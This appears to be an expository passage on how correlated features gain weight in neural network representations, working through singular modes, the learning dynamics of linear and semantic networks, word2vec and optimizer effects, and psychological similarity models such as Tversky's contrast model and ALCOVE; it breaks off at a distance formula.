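# Feature correlation and the weighting of dimensions in learned neural representations

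## What does it mean for a representation to weight a dimension?

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units with adjustable connections. When it takes in an item, such as a picture or a word, each unit responds with some level of activity. The network's representation of the item is the list of these levels. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Training adjusts the connections, which moves the points, so that some items move apart while others stay close together. Neuroscientists describe populations of neurons in the same terms, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, characterize a representation by how its points lie relative to one another.

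The points usually lie far apart along some directions and close together along others. One long-standing explanation is that features that occur together are weighted more heavily. Feathers, wings, beaks and flight tend to occur in the same animals, so a learner might place birds far from everything else, while a property that doesn't regularly occur with others, such as being yellow, might separate items only a little. Whether networks behave this way matters for psychological theories of similarity and for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned from its internal activity.

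A few terms need fixing first. A feature is a property of an item that can be present, absent or graded, such as "can fly" or "red". A dimension is a direction in the representation along which items can differ. It may coincide with a single unit, but usually it runs across many. The weight of a dimension is the share of the squared distance between items that lies along it. (Engineers also call the strength of a connection between two units a "weight", which is a different thing.)

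### Four items and their distances

A small example makes these definitions exact. Its four items come from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which gives them five properties. The version here adds growth, which all four items share, and roots, which only the plants have.

| | grows | moves | flies | swims | roots | bark | petals |
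|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The squared distance between two items is the sum of their squared differences in each column. Canary and salmon differ only in flying and swimming, so their squared distance is 2. Canary and oak differ in moving, flying, roots and bark, so their squared distance is 4. The squared distance is also 2 for oak and rose, and 4 for every other animal–plant pair. This calculation counts each feature equally.

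For items $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a direction $u$ of length one, the weight of that direction is

$$w(u) = \frac{\sum_{i<k} \left(u \cdot (x_i - x_k)\right)^2}{\sum_{i<k} \lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2}.$$

The top line keeps only the part of each difference that lies along $u$, and the bottom line is the whole squared distance over all pairs. Because the distances are squared, the weights of a full set of perpendicular dimensions add up to one, by Pythagoras. In the table, the six pairs have a total squared distance of 20. "Moves" separates four of the pairs, so its weight is 4/20, or 20%, and "roots" has the same weight. "Flies", "swims", "bark" and "petals" each separate three pairs, so each has a weight of 15%. Every item has "grows", so it separates no pairs and its weight is zero.

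### Covariance, principal components and singular values

The variance of a feature is its average squared deviation from its mean. The sum of the squared distances over all pairs of items, divided by the square of the number of items, equals the total variance (here 20/16, or 1.25). A dimension's share of the total variance is therefore also its weight.

Covariance extends the idea to two features. It is the average, over all items, of the product of the two features' deviations from their means. It is positive when the features tend to occur together and negative when one tends to occur without the other. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) treats a large covariance as redundancy, since one measurement can then be used to predict the other. "Moves" and "flies" have a covariance of 0.125, and "moves" and "roots" have one of −0.25. Correlation is covariance rescaled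 to run from −1 to 1. The correlations for these pairs are about 0.58 and exactly −1, so no item in this set that moves has roots.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. In Shlens's example, three badly placed cameras film a ball on a spring, and each camera records two numbers at each moment. Because the ball moves back and forth along a single line, the six numbers are correlated, and the analysis recovers that line.

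In the table of animals and plants, the leading component is a direction from plants to animals. It has a weight of 60%, although no single column has more than 20%. The difference is due entirely to correlation, because if the seven features kept their individual variances but were uncorrelated, no direction could exceed 20%. Moving, lacking roots, flying and swimming are all associated with animals rather than plants, so their variances combine along this direction.

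Singular value decomposition reaches the same directions by a route that keeps the items in view as well. Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, introduces it through a picture. Multiplying by a matrix turns a circle into an ellipse, and there is always a pair of perpendicular directions in the circle that lands on the ellipse's long and short axes. The singular values are the half-lengths of those axes, so they record how hard the matrix stretches each direction. Applied to a table of items and features, the decomposition splits the table into modes. Each mode links a pattern over items to a pattern over features, with a singular value as its strength. After subtracting each column's mean, the table has three:

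| Mode | Item side | Feature side | Singular value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal–plant | canary and salmon against oak and rose | moves against roots; at half strength, flies and swims against bark and petals | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 60% |
| canary–salmon | canary against salmon | flies against swims | 1 | 20% |
| oak–rose | oak against rose | bark against petals | 1 | 20% |

The weights follow the squares of the singular values, 3 to 1 to 1. They also account for the individual distances. Of the squared distance of 4 between canary and oak, 3 lies along the animal–plant dimension and one half along each of the others. The squared distance of 2 between canary and salmon lies entirely along the canary–salmon dimension. (Since the two smaller singular values tie, any other perpendicular pair of directions in the same plane would do as well. These two are simply the easiest to name.)

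Saxe and colleagues do not subtract the column means, which adds a mode on which all the items score the same. Here that mode would have the largest singular value, √7 (about 2.65), with "grows" as its strongest feature, even though it does not distinguish between items. A large singular value therefore indicates weight only for modes on which the items differ.

When a set of features varies together across the same items, as on the feature side of the animal–plant mode, the pattern is called coherent covariation, a term from earlier work by Timothy Rogers and James McClelland.

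### Weight and decodability

A feature can be readable from a representation and still contribute little to the distances between items. Suppose a network recorded flight as 0.1 instead of 1. Flight's contribution to the squared distance between canary and salmon would drop from 1 to 0.01, and the total from 2 to 1.01. A rule that classifies an animal as flying whenever the value exceeds 0.05 would still make no mistakes.

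Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to compute two independent yes-or-no features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both without error on inputs that were not in its training data. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard feature, so someone who saw only that plot could reasonably conclude that the network had learned a single task.

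Those percentages are the share of the variance in the network's activity that can be predicted from the value of a feature. This measure works well when features are independent, as they were in this experiment. When features are correlated, the same variance can count toward several of them. In the animals-and-plants table, "moves" would explain 60% of the variance, and "roots" would explain the same 60%. So the percentages for correlated features can't be added to get the total variance explained, and a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean that a feature has its own dimension.

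Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) show in *Representational models* that what a linear readout can recover depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. A tiny difference may be enough in an artificial network that produces identical activity every time it receives the same item, but the same difference could be lost in the noise of a brain scan.

A feature's weight, its decodability and the network's use of it are measured separately, and a feature can be decodable without playing any part in what the network does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information that an observer can decode from the information that later stages of the network use. Showing that the network uses some information normally requires removing or changing it and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected.

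### Correlation between features and correlation with a label

"Correlated features" also has two meanings. Here it refers to features that tend to occur together across items. It can also refer to features that correlate with a label, the answer someone wants the network to give. Such a feature is useful for predicting the label whether or not it tends to occur with any other feature.

A feature can be correlated with other features without being correlated with the label a network is trained on. For example, the label "kept indoors" could be true of the canary and the rose (in a pot) and false of the salmon and the oak. "Moves" and "roots" predict each other perfectly, but neither has any correlation with this label. "Flies" and "petals" never occur in the same item, yet each has a correlation of about 0.58 with the label. If a network trained on this label came to weight flight heavily,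 that would show that networks favour features that predict the label, but not whether features gain weight from being correlated with each other.

The distinction is somewhat less clear when a network must output all the features of each item, as in the model of Saxe and colleagues, because every feature is then also a label. Features in that case differ mostly in how many others they vary with, which makes it a good setting for isolating feature correlation.

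### Three things that "reweighting" can mean

A claim that training reweights the dimensions of a representation may be about the order in which the network learns them. Partway through training, a network might represent canary and oak differently but still represent canary and salmon identically. It would then have learned the animal–plant dimension first, but its final representation could still have the same squared distances as the raw table, 4 between canary and oak and 2 between canary and salmon.

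A stronger claim is that the dimension ends up larger, and whether this is true depends on the baseline. The animal–plant direction has 60% of the squared distance in the raw table, before any learning. A network that merely copied the table would show the same 60%, so a large leading component in a trained network is not by itself evidence that learning amplified anything. To show amplification, one has to compare the component with the raw features, with the network before training, or with a network that learned from equally frequent but uncorrelated features. Size and timing are separate, but they are easy to confuse because in the model of Saxe and colleagues a single quantity, the singular value, determines both how soon the network learns a mode and how strong the mode finally becomes. A network with no hidden layer reaches the same final strengths but learns all its modes at nearly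 the same time.

The remaining possibility is that the dimensions themselves rotate relative to the features. Instead of one direction for movement and another for roots, the network might develop a single direction from plants to animals that represents both features. Which units carry a direction is a separate and often arbitrary matter. Saxe and colleagues found that, for networks that start from small random connections, training determines the hidden representation only up to a rotation, so two such networks can have quite different units but the same distances between items.

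Rotation is also the biggest difference between psychological models of similarity and trained networks. A fixed-basis model starts with set dimensions, such as the seven columns of the table, and can only change how much each one counts. Training produces a learned basis, which can include a direction for the whole animal–plant contrast even though the table has no such column. Neither the columns nor the learned directions are uniquely correct. Shlens calls the starting axes of a data set a "naive basis" because they reflect how somebody happened to take the measurements, and Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that different sets of features, suitably weighted and combined, can produce exactly the same geometry.

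Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two methods. Representational similarity analysis, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe it, computes the distance between every pair of items in each of two systems, then correlates the two sets of distances. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict some property from a network's representations. Similarity analysis is therefore sensitive mainly to weight, while a probe is sensitive mainly to decodability, so the two methods can give different results for the same network. Using similarity analysis, Lampinen and colleagues found that a network that performed both the easy and the hard task had representations very similar to those of a network that performed only the easy task, and very different from those of one that performed only the hard task.

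## Why does gradient learning favour features that vary together?

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The training procedure compares the network's output for an item with the correct output, then changes every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. When a network has to predict many features, the procedure adds up the errors on all of them. Although this rule contains no term for correlation, correlated features dominate early training because the changes that reduce the error on one also reduce the error on the others.

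### Changes that accumulate and changes that cancel

Rogers and McClelland explain the effect in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition* with a small network that David Rumelhart introduced in 1990. The network receives an item, such as "robin", and a relation, such as "can", and must switch on the attributes that complete the sentence, here "move", "grow" and "fly". Each item has its own input unit, so at the outset a pine is no more similar to an oak than to a salmon. The item units feed a layer of eight units, whose activity is the network's representation of the item. The connections begin small and random, so all the items start with nearly the same representation.

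Suppose the network still represents canary, robin, salmon and sunfish with the same internal pattern. A change that makes it more likely to answer "move" for the canary does the same for the other three. All four animals move, so the changes from training on each of them accumulate. A change toward "fly" is right for the canary and the robin but wrong for the two fish, so training on the fish reverses it. While the four animals share a pattern, the network can learn what they have in common but very little about how they differ.

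The connections leading into the representation layer depend on an error signal that travels backwards from the outputs. Rogers and McClelland point out that this signal is much stronger when it passes through connections that already do something useful, which none do at first. But several properties distinguish plants from animals, and their weak signals all push the representations in the same direction, so the two groups separate slightly. The outgoing connections begin to use this separation to predict properties such as moving and having roots. This strengthens the signals coming back, which separates the groups further. The process slows as the network learns to predict those properties, and stops when no error remains to send back. By then the weaker signals from properties that distinguish birds from fish have built up, and the same process separates those two groups.

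In a simulation with eight items, the representations had almost no structure after 50 passes through the training set. After 100 passes, the animals had separated from the plants, but the oak was still grouped with the rose instead of the pine. After 150 passes, the finer groups were correct too.

A larger simulation used inputs that made some items more alike than others. Its 21 items were 13 animals (birds, fish and land animals) and 8 plants (trees and flowers). The input for each item listed properties that might be visible in a picture, such as colours, wings, legs, gills, petals and branches, instead of using one unit per item. On these properties birds resembled other birds and trees resembled other trees, but nothing linked trees with flowers, or birds with fish. The properties common to all animals, such as moving and having skin, appeared only among the outputs. The network still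 separated animals from plants first, and only later separated the narrower categories that were already visible in its input.

The network didn't discover the animal–plant distinction unaided, because the distinction was present in the outputs it had to produce. The simulation does show that training can give a representation a similarity structure that its inputs lack, starting with the largest set of covarying properties. It also relies on a choice that Rogers and McClelland acknowledge. A single "can move" unit for all animals assumes that a flounder's movement and a gazelle's already have something detectable in common. (The names of the units are irrelevant. Relabelling them all with arbitrary symbols would leave the learning unchanged.)

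Rogers and McClelland then gave the trained network new items without changing its connections. Four new birds had many visible properties in common. A fifth shared only its wings with them, while a new fish shared five of its six properties with at least half of the four birds. The fish therefore overlapped more with the four birds, and early in training the network represented it as more similar to them. Later in training, the network placed the fifth bird closer to the four birds than it placed the fish. Wings had covaried with many other properties during training and the other visible properties had not, so the network gave wings more weight than they had in the input. Rogers and McClelland call this acquired salience.

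### Separating correlation from frequency

Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, discuss a comparison that helps separate the effect of covariation from that of frequency. In the eight-item training set, three items are yellow (the canary, the daisy and the sunfish) and only two have wings (the canary and the robin). The network nevertheless learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow. It learned that the canary is yellow at roughly the same time as it learned that the canary can sing, although no other item sings. It could learn neither property until it could tell the canary from the robin.

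Properties that every item has, such as growing, are an extreme case. The network learned them fastest, because no item ever reversed what it had learned from the others. Yet they contributed almost nothing to the differences between representations, because they push every item in the same direction. This corresponds, during learning, to the zero weight of the "grows" column in the animals-and-plants table.

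A further simulation held frequency constant. It had 16 items and 24 properties, with each property true of exactly four items. Half the properties came in coherent sets of three that always occurred together, and Rogers and McClelland scattered the other half across the items. Any one property could have served equally well to group four items, but the network grouped the items by the coherent sets and learned those properties much sooner. In a variant, each item had six coherent properties, six that came in perfectly correlated pairs, and six scattered ones, all equally frequent. The network learned the coherent properties first, then the pairs, then the scattered ones. Pairwise correlation therefore helps, but membership of a larger set helps considerably more. This is the clearest evidence in this work that covariation itself matters, because frequency cannot explain the order.

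### Solving the learning equations

These simulations show the effect in particular networks but do not give its size. Saxe and colleagues obtained exact formulas by using linear units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Their network has one hidden layer, whose activity for an input vector $x$ is $h = W^1x$, and the predicted features are $\hat{y} = W^2W^1x$. The hidden layer adds no expressive power and changes only how the network learns.

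If each training step is small, the average effect of many steps depends on just two summaries of the data. One is $\Sigma^{x}$, the average of $xx^\top$, which records how the inputs relate to each other. The other is $\Sigma^{yx}$, the average of $yx^\top$, which records which features go with which inputs. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives

$$\tau\frac{dW^1}{dt} = W^{2\top}\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2W^1\Sigma^x\right), \qquad \tau\frac{dW^2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2W^1\Sigma^x\right)W^{1\top},$$

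where $\tau$ sets the time scale and is longer when the steps are smaller. The bracket is the part of the input–feature relationship that the network has yet to learn. Each layer's rate of change also contains the other layer. This is the loop that Rogers and McClelland described, in which incoming connections improve only to the extent that outgoing ones can use them, and the other way round.

The equations are hard to solve as they stand, because every connection affects every other. Saxe and colleagues simplify them by assuming uncorrelated inputs, so that $\Sigma^x$ is the identity matrix, and by splitting $\Sigma^{yx}$ into its modes:

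$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha\top}.$$

Here $v^\alpha$ is the item side of mode $\alpha$, $u^\alpha$ is the feature side, and $s_\alpha$ is the singular value. When the equations are rewritten in terms of the modes, the modes stop interacting. Let $c$ be the strength with which the first layer carries a given mode and $d$ the strength with which the second layer does. Then

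$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd).$$

If both layers start small, $c$ and $d$ are roughly equal and stay so. The network's overall strength on the mode is $a = cd$, and combining the two equations gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a).$$

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. While $a$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of $2s/\tau$. Growth slows as $a$ approaches $s$ and then stops. From a starting value $a^0$, the full curve is

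$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a^0}.$$

A mode that starts at a small value $\varepsilon$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of its final strength after a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

Doubling the singular value $s$ roughly halves the learning time. Because early growth is exponential, a modest difference in $s$ compounds. When the modes start very small, each one seems to be learned suddenly after a long period of little change.

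The remaining quantity is the hidden representation. Since the two layers share the strength $a$ equally, the first layer carries $\sqrt{a}$, and the coordinate of item $i$ along mode $\alpha$ is

$$h_i^\alpha = \sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\;v_i^\alpha.$$

A network without a hidden layer follows a simpler equation, $\tau\, db/dt = s - b$, where $b$ is its strength on the mode. The rate is not multiplied by $b$, so there is no loop. Starting from zero, every mode reaches 63% of its final strength by time $\tau$, whatever its singular value. The learning time is $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$, which barely depends on $s$. The deeper network therefore learns modes at staggered times because its two layers multiply each other, and the correlations in the data determine the order.

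### Distances between the four items

To apply this network to the canary, salmon, oak and rose, we give each item its own input unit and sum over the four items instead of averaging, which changes only the unit of time. $\Sigma^{yx}$ is then the transposed feature table, with the singular values √7, √3, 1 and 1 given earlier, and $\Sigma^x$ is the identity. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learning times are about 2.1τ for the mode that all items share, 3.0τ for animal–plant and 4.6τ for the two finer modes. Without a hidden layer, they would be about 5.6τ, 5.2τ and 4.6τ, so the order would reverse and the times would be much closer together.

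The squared distance between two items in the hidden layer is the sum over modes of $a_\alpha$ times the squared difference in their $v$ values. Canary and oak differ by 1 along the animal–plant mode and by $1/\sqrt{2}$ along each of the two finer modes, so their squared distance at the end of training is √3 + ½ + ½, or about 2.73. Canary and salmon differ by √2 along a single mode of strength 1, so their squared distance is 2.

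| | canary–salmon | canary–oak | ratio | weight of animal–plant dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inputs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| hidden layer, start | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 33% |
| hidden layer, 1.5τ | 0.34 | 1.06 | 3.1 | 72% |
| hidden layer, 3τ | 1.61 | 2.53 | 1.57 | 52% |
| hidden layer, end | 2 | 2.73 | 1.37 | 46% |
| raw features | 2 | 4 | 2 | 60% |

Whether training has amplified the animal–plant dimension therefore depends on the baseline and the stage of training. The trained network gives the dimension more weight than the inputs do, since they place all items equally far apart, but less than the raw features do. Partway through training, the dimension has more weight than in either the inputs or the raw features. The height of this peak depends on the starting strength of the modes. If they start at 0.0001, the value Saxe and colleagues used in their simulation, the ratio climbs to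 about 16 before falling back to the same 1.37.

Distances between the outputs have yet another ratio, 2, because the outputs match the raw features at the end of training. Saxe and colleagues show mathematically that when the network solves the task with the smallest possible connections, the matrix of similarities between outputs is the square of the matrix of similarities between hidden representations. Every distinction between categories is then sharper in behaviour than in the activity that produces it. Saxe and colleagues mention some evidence of this in brain recordings, but say that nobody has yet tested the exact relation in detail.

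Learning the modes at different times also produces temporary mistakes. Once the network has learned the shared mode and the animal–plant mode, each adds 0.25 to its prediction that the salmon flies. Only the canary–salmon mode, which contributes −0.5, corrects this. With very small initial connections, the prediction rises almost to 0.5 before it returns to zero. A network without a hidden layer never makes this mistake, because all its modes grow together. Saxe and colleagues compare the error to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

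### Copies of a feature

The solution also shows how much weight features gain from being correlated. If a feature forms a mode of its own, with singular value $s$, adding exact copies until there are $k$ identical features still leaves a single mode, because they all share one pattern over items. The squares of the singular values add, so the mode's singular value becomes $\sqrt{k}\,s$.

In the raw features, squared distance along the mode goes as the square of the singular value, so it grows by a factor of $k$. In the hidden layer it goes as the singular value itself and grows by only $\sqrt{k}$. Four copies double the hidden squared distance, and nine copies triple it. Learning also becomes faster by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{k}$, ignoring the logarithm. The same reasoning suggests why Rogers and McClelland's network learned coherent sets before pairs and pairs before single properties.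 A set of six identical features has a singular value √6 times that of one feature, and a pair has √2 times. (The match is only approximate, since their units were nonlinear and their scattered properties overlapped somewhat.)

At least in this network, correlation makes the dimension that the $k$ copies share larger than any one feature would have had alone, but it reduces the features' total contribution to squared distance in the hidden layer. If the $k$ features were uncorrelated with each other and each varied as much as before, each would form its own mode with singular value $s$, and their combined contribution would be proportional to $ks$. The $k$ copies together contribute only $\sqrt{k}\,s$, since one hidden direction is enough to represent them all. For four features, that is one dimension of size $2s$ instead of four dimensions of size $s$.

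### How coherent a category must be

Real features rarely copy each other exactly, and most data contain chance correlations. Saxe and colleagues therefore ask how strong a set of covarying features must be to stand out from noise. They take $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features and hide a category of $K_o$ items and $K_f$ features inside them. Within the category each feature is present with probability $p$, and elsewhere with a lower probability $q$. Whether the network finds the category depends only on its coherence,

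$$C = \mathrm{SNR}\,\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

If $C$ is 1 or less, none of the learned dimensions lines up with the category, but above 1 the match improves as $C$ rises. This result holds in the limit where the numbers of items and features both grow large.

The formula multiplies the number of items in a category by the number of features they share, so a category needs enough of both. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items needs at least 32 covarying features to reach the threshold. A single feature shared by 40 items has a coherence of about 0.03 and would need to be over thirty times more distinctive. Saxe and colleagues give 40 items and 40 features as an example of a small category that the network learns easily, which seems generous. The category's coherence of about 1.26 is high enough for the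 network to detect it, but by their formula the correlation between the learned pattern and the true one is only between 0.4 and 0.5.

For categories nested inside one another, Saxe and colleagues measure coherence by the singular value itself. Its square equals an item's total similarity to members of its own category minus its total similarity to members of a sister category. This holds in the table if similarity is the number of shared features. The canary shares 3 features with itself, 2 with the salmon and 1 with each plant. For animals against plants, the difference is (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3, which is the square of the singular value √3. For canary against salmon, it is 3 − 2 = 1.

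Broad distinctions are usually stronger because they sum over more items, but they don't have to be. If the members of neighbouring mid-level categories have opposite features, so that their similarity is negative, the mid-level distinction becomes stronger and the broader one weaker. The network may then learn "bird" before "animal". Rogers and McClelland similarly argue in their book that networks have no general bias toward broad classes. Training would do little to separate toys from tools, for instance, if the members of each class had few properties in common.

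Coherence also depends on the entire data set. Saxe and colleagues add one feature, bright colouring, to the canary and the rose. The animal–plant mode keeps its singular value of √3. The two finer modes are replaced by one that separates bright items from dull ones, with a singular value of about 1.36, and one that separates the canary and oak from the salmon and rose, with a singular value of 1. This changes the dimensions that distinguish the salmon from the canary, even though the salmon's features are the same as before.

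### Beyond the linear network

The exact solution assumes linear units, small steps, uncorrelated inputs, a hidden layer wide enough to hold every mode, and small initial connections that are roughly balanced between the layers. Networks that start with large connections can end up with quite different internal distances, even when their outputs are the same.

The order of learning doesn't depend on all of these conditions. The 21-item network had nonlinear units and correlated inputs, and it still learned the animal–plant distinction first. Linearity matters more for another of Rogers and McClelland's results. They added size and brightness to their plants and animals so that size distinguished trees from flowers, while brightness distinguished birds from fish. They then gave the trained network four new objects that varied in both. The network grouped the objects by size when all four had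 roots, and by brightness when all four had skin. A linear network couldn't do this, because a property shared by all four objects would shift their representations equally and leave the distances between them unchanged. In a nonlinear network, the weight of a dimension may therefore depend on the kind of item.

Recent papers have extended the solution by Saxe and colleagues. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analyses networks of rectified linear units, a common nonlinear unit that outputs zero for negative input, by calculating the training dynamics of linear modules within them. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the solution to study a simplified model that learns vectors for both words and their contexts.

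The extension closest to ordinary language data concerns word2vec, a widely used method that gives each word a vector by learning which words appear near each other. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replace word2vec's error function with a polynomial approximation that behaves very similarly in practice. This lets them calculate the course of training and the final vectors from the statistics of the text and the training settings. They find that these models learn perpendicular subspaces one at a time, much as the linear network learns its modes.

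As *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) summarizes the result, the vectors come to represent the strongest modes of a normalized co-occurrence table. The table's values are close to pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words appear together than their separate frequencies would predict. Two words therefore don't get a high score merely because both are common. This is similar to the finding about wings and yellowness, but the correction for frequency here is part of the error function, while the advantage of wings in Rumelhart's network arose from the dynamics of learning.

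The preference for strong modes also depends on the update rule. Muon, an optimizer now used to train large language models, splits the matrix of proposed changes at each step into modes and sets all their strengths to the same value. In the four-item network, this would make every mode grow at the same speed, and the weaker ones would finish first because they have less far to go. If the layers stayed balanced, the final squared distances would still be 2 and 2.73, but their ratio would rise from 1 to 1.37 without the peak in between. The early dominance of correlated features therefore comes from plain gradient descent, while their extra weight at the end can remain under a different rule.

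*Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di et al., 2026) analyses a less artificial case, in which a simplified transformer learns facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". Each fact combines a subject (France) with a relation (capital). All facts are equally common, but if there are more subjects than relations, each relation appears in more facts than each subject does. An idealized form of gradient descent learns the information tied to relations first. Subject information takes longer to learn, by a factor that grows as the square root of the ratio of subjects to relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, this factor was about 2, as the theory predicts. Under an idealized form of Muon, it was close to 1. For an idealized version of Adam, another common optimizer, the order depended on how the model encoded its words, and some encodings reversed it. Because the imbalance in this task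 is in frequency rather than covariation, the result supports the general mechanism more than the specific claim about correlated features.

Learning all modes at the same speed can have drawbacks. Li and colleagues cite Dragutinović and colleagues (2026), who experimented with a simplified Muon and found that it can make networks worse at discovering representations shared by several tasks and more likely to rely on misleading features.

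## What can a fixed-basis model of similarity do with correlated features?

Most of the mathematical models of similarity that psychologists have built have a fixed basis, so they can't replace two dimensions, such as height and weight, with a new one that combines them. If two animals differ in height and weight by given amounts, these models treat them as equally different whether the taller one is heavier or lighter, even if taller animals are nearly always heavier.

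### Points, feature sets and clusters

Roger Shepard's spatial model represents items as points in a psychological space. A procedure called multidimensional scaling finds the points from people's similarity ratings, or from how often they mistake one item for another. If someone learns that one item has a consequence, such as being poisonous, Shepard proposed that their expectation that another item has it too falls exponentially with the distance $d$ between them:

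$$g = e^{-d}.$$

He derived this by assuming that the consequence belongs to some region of the space. The learner knows that the first item is inside the region, but not where the region lies or how big it is, so nearby items are the most likely to be inside it too. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) generalizes the argument to also cover items described by lists of features. The exponential curve also appears when nobody teaches the categories. Alvarez's *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization* describes a task in which people made up names for unfamiliar objects, and the probability that two objects received the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

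Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, objected to representing items as points at all. The distance from one point to another is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Tversky's contrast model describes items $a$ and $b$ by their sets of features, $A$ and $B$:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

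The first term measures the features the items share, and the other two measure the features that only one item has. The function $f$ gives the salience of a set of features. The constants $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary with the task, and unequal values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ produce the asymmetry.

The model takes the features as given, but their salience can change. It depends partly on intensity, such as the loudness of a sound, and partly on what Tversky called diagnosticity, the importance of the classifications that a feature supports. "Real" has no diagnostic value among actual animals, since they all have it, but it gains some when centaurs and mermaids join the set. ("Grows" has zero weight among the canary, salmon, oak and rose for the same reason.)

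Tversky tested this principle by asking people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky argued that with Norway in the set, people grouped Sweden with Norway and Austria with Hungary, which made the features shared within each group more salient. Across 20 such comparisons, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

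A simpler explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden because the two are alike. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the studies and again found a shift, averaging 4.75%. After they ruled out this kind of substitution, only 0.41% remained, which was not statistically significant. FORRT's public record of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Features of similarity*. The mixed evidence matters because diagnosticity is the only mechanism in Tversky's model that could give features extra weight for varying together. Features that divide a set of items in the same way make that division more obvious, and grouping the items accordingly should make each of those features more salient.

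Additive clustering, which Shepard developed with Phipps Arabie, also describes items by yes-or-no properties, but infers the properties from similarity data. The similarity of items $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk},$$

where $f_{ik}$ is 1 if item $i$ belongs to cluster $k$ and 0 otherwise. Clusters can overlap, and the analysis estimates both their members and their weights. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, use the same formula with graded features from a trained image network in place of the clusters. They keep those features and fit only the weights.

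### Attention weights, and how ALCOVE learns them

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model applies Shepard's idea to categories. A person stores every example they have seen, and the probability of putting a new item $x$ in category $A$ depends on its similarity to the stored examples:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in A} s(x,y)}{\sum_{\text{all } y} s(x,y)}, \qquad s(x,y) = \exp\Big(-c \sum_m w_m |x_m - y_m|\Big).$$

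Here $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the attention weights $w_m$ add up to one. This version uses city-block distance, which adds the differences across dimensions. Another version uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

The positions of the items stay the same from task to task, and only the attention weights change. Nosofsky tested whether this was enough to predict categorization in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. He worked out the positions of 16 stimuli from people's confusions between them, then used the same positions to predict how people would sort them in four category tasks. The predictions were accurate, provided that attention could change the similarities among the stimuli from one task to the next.

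The generalized context model doesn't explain how people arrive at the right attention weights. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, adds a learning rule by turning the model into a network. It has one input unit per dimension and one hidden unit for each training example. If $h_{ji}$ is the position of example $j$ on dimension $i$, the activity of its hidden unit for an item $x$ is

$$a_j = \exp\left[-c\left(\sum_i \alpha_i |h_{ji} - x_i|^r\right)^{q/r}\right],$$

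where $\alpha_i$ is the attention to dimension $i$, $r$ selects city-block ($r=1$) or Euclidean ($r=2$) distance, and $q$ sets the shape of the fall-off. Each category's output is a weighted sum of the hidden activities. Gradient descent on the error adjusts these output connections and the attention strengths, while the hidden units stay where the training examples put them.

Suppose four items form the corners of a square, with the left two in one category and the right two in another. ALCOVE increases attention to the horizontal dimension and reduces attention to the vertical one, which moves the categories apart and brings the members of each closer together. Kruschke notes that it can't stretch the square along a diagonal. ALCOVE learns attention only from errors in its category predictions, so features gain attention when they correlate with the category label, but not merely because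 they predict each other.

### Diagonal and full weight matrices

A single formula makes it easier to compare these models with a trained network:

$$d^2 = (x-y)^\top W (x-y).$$

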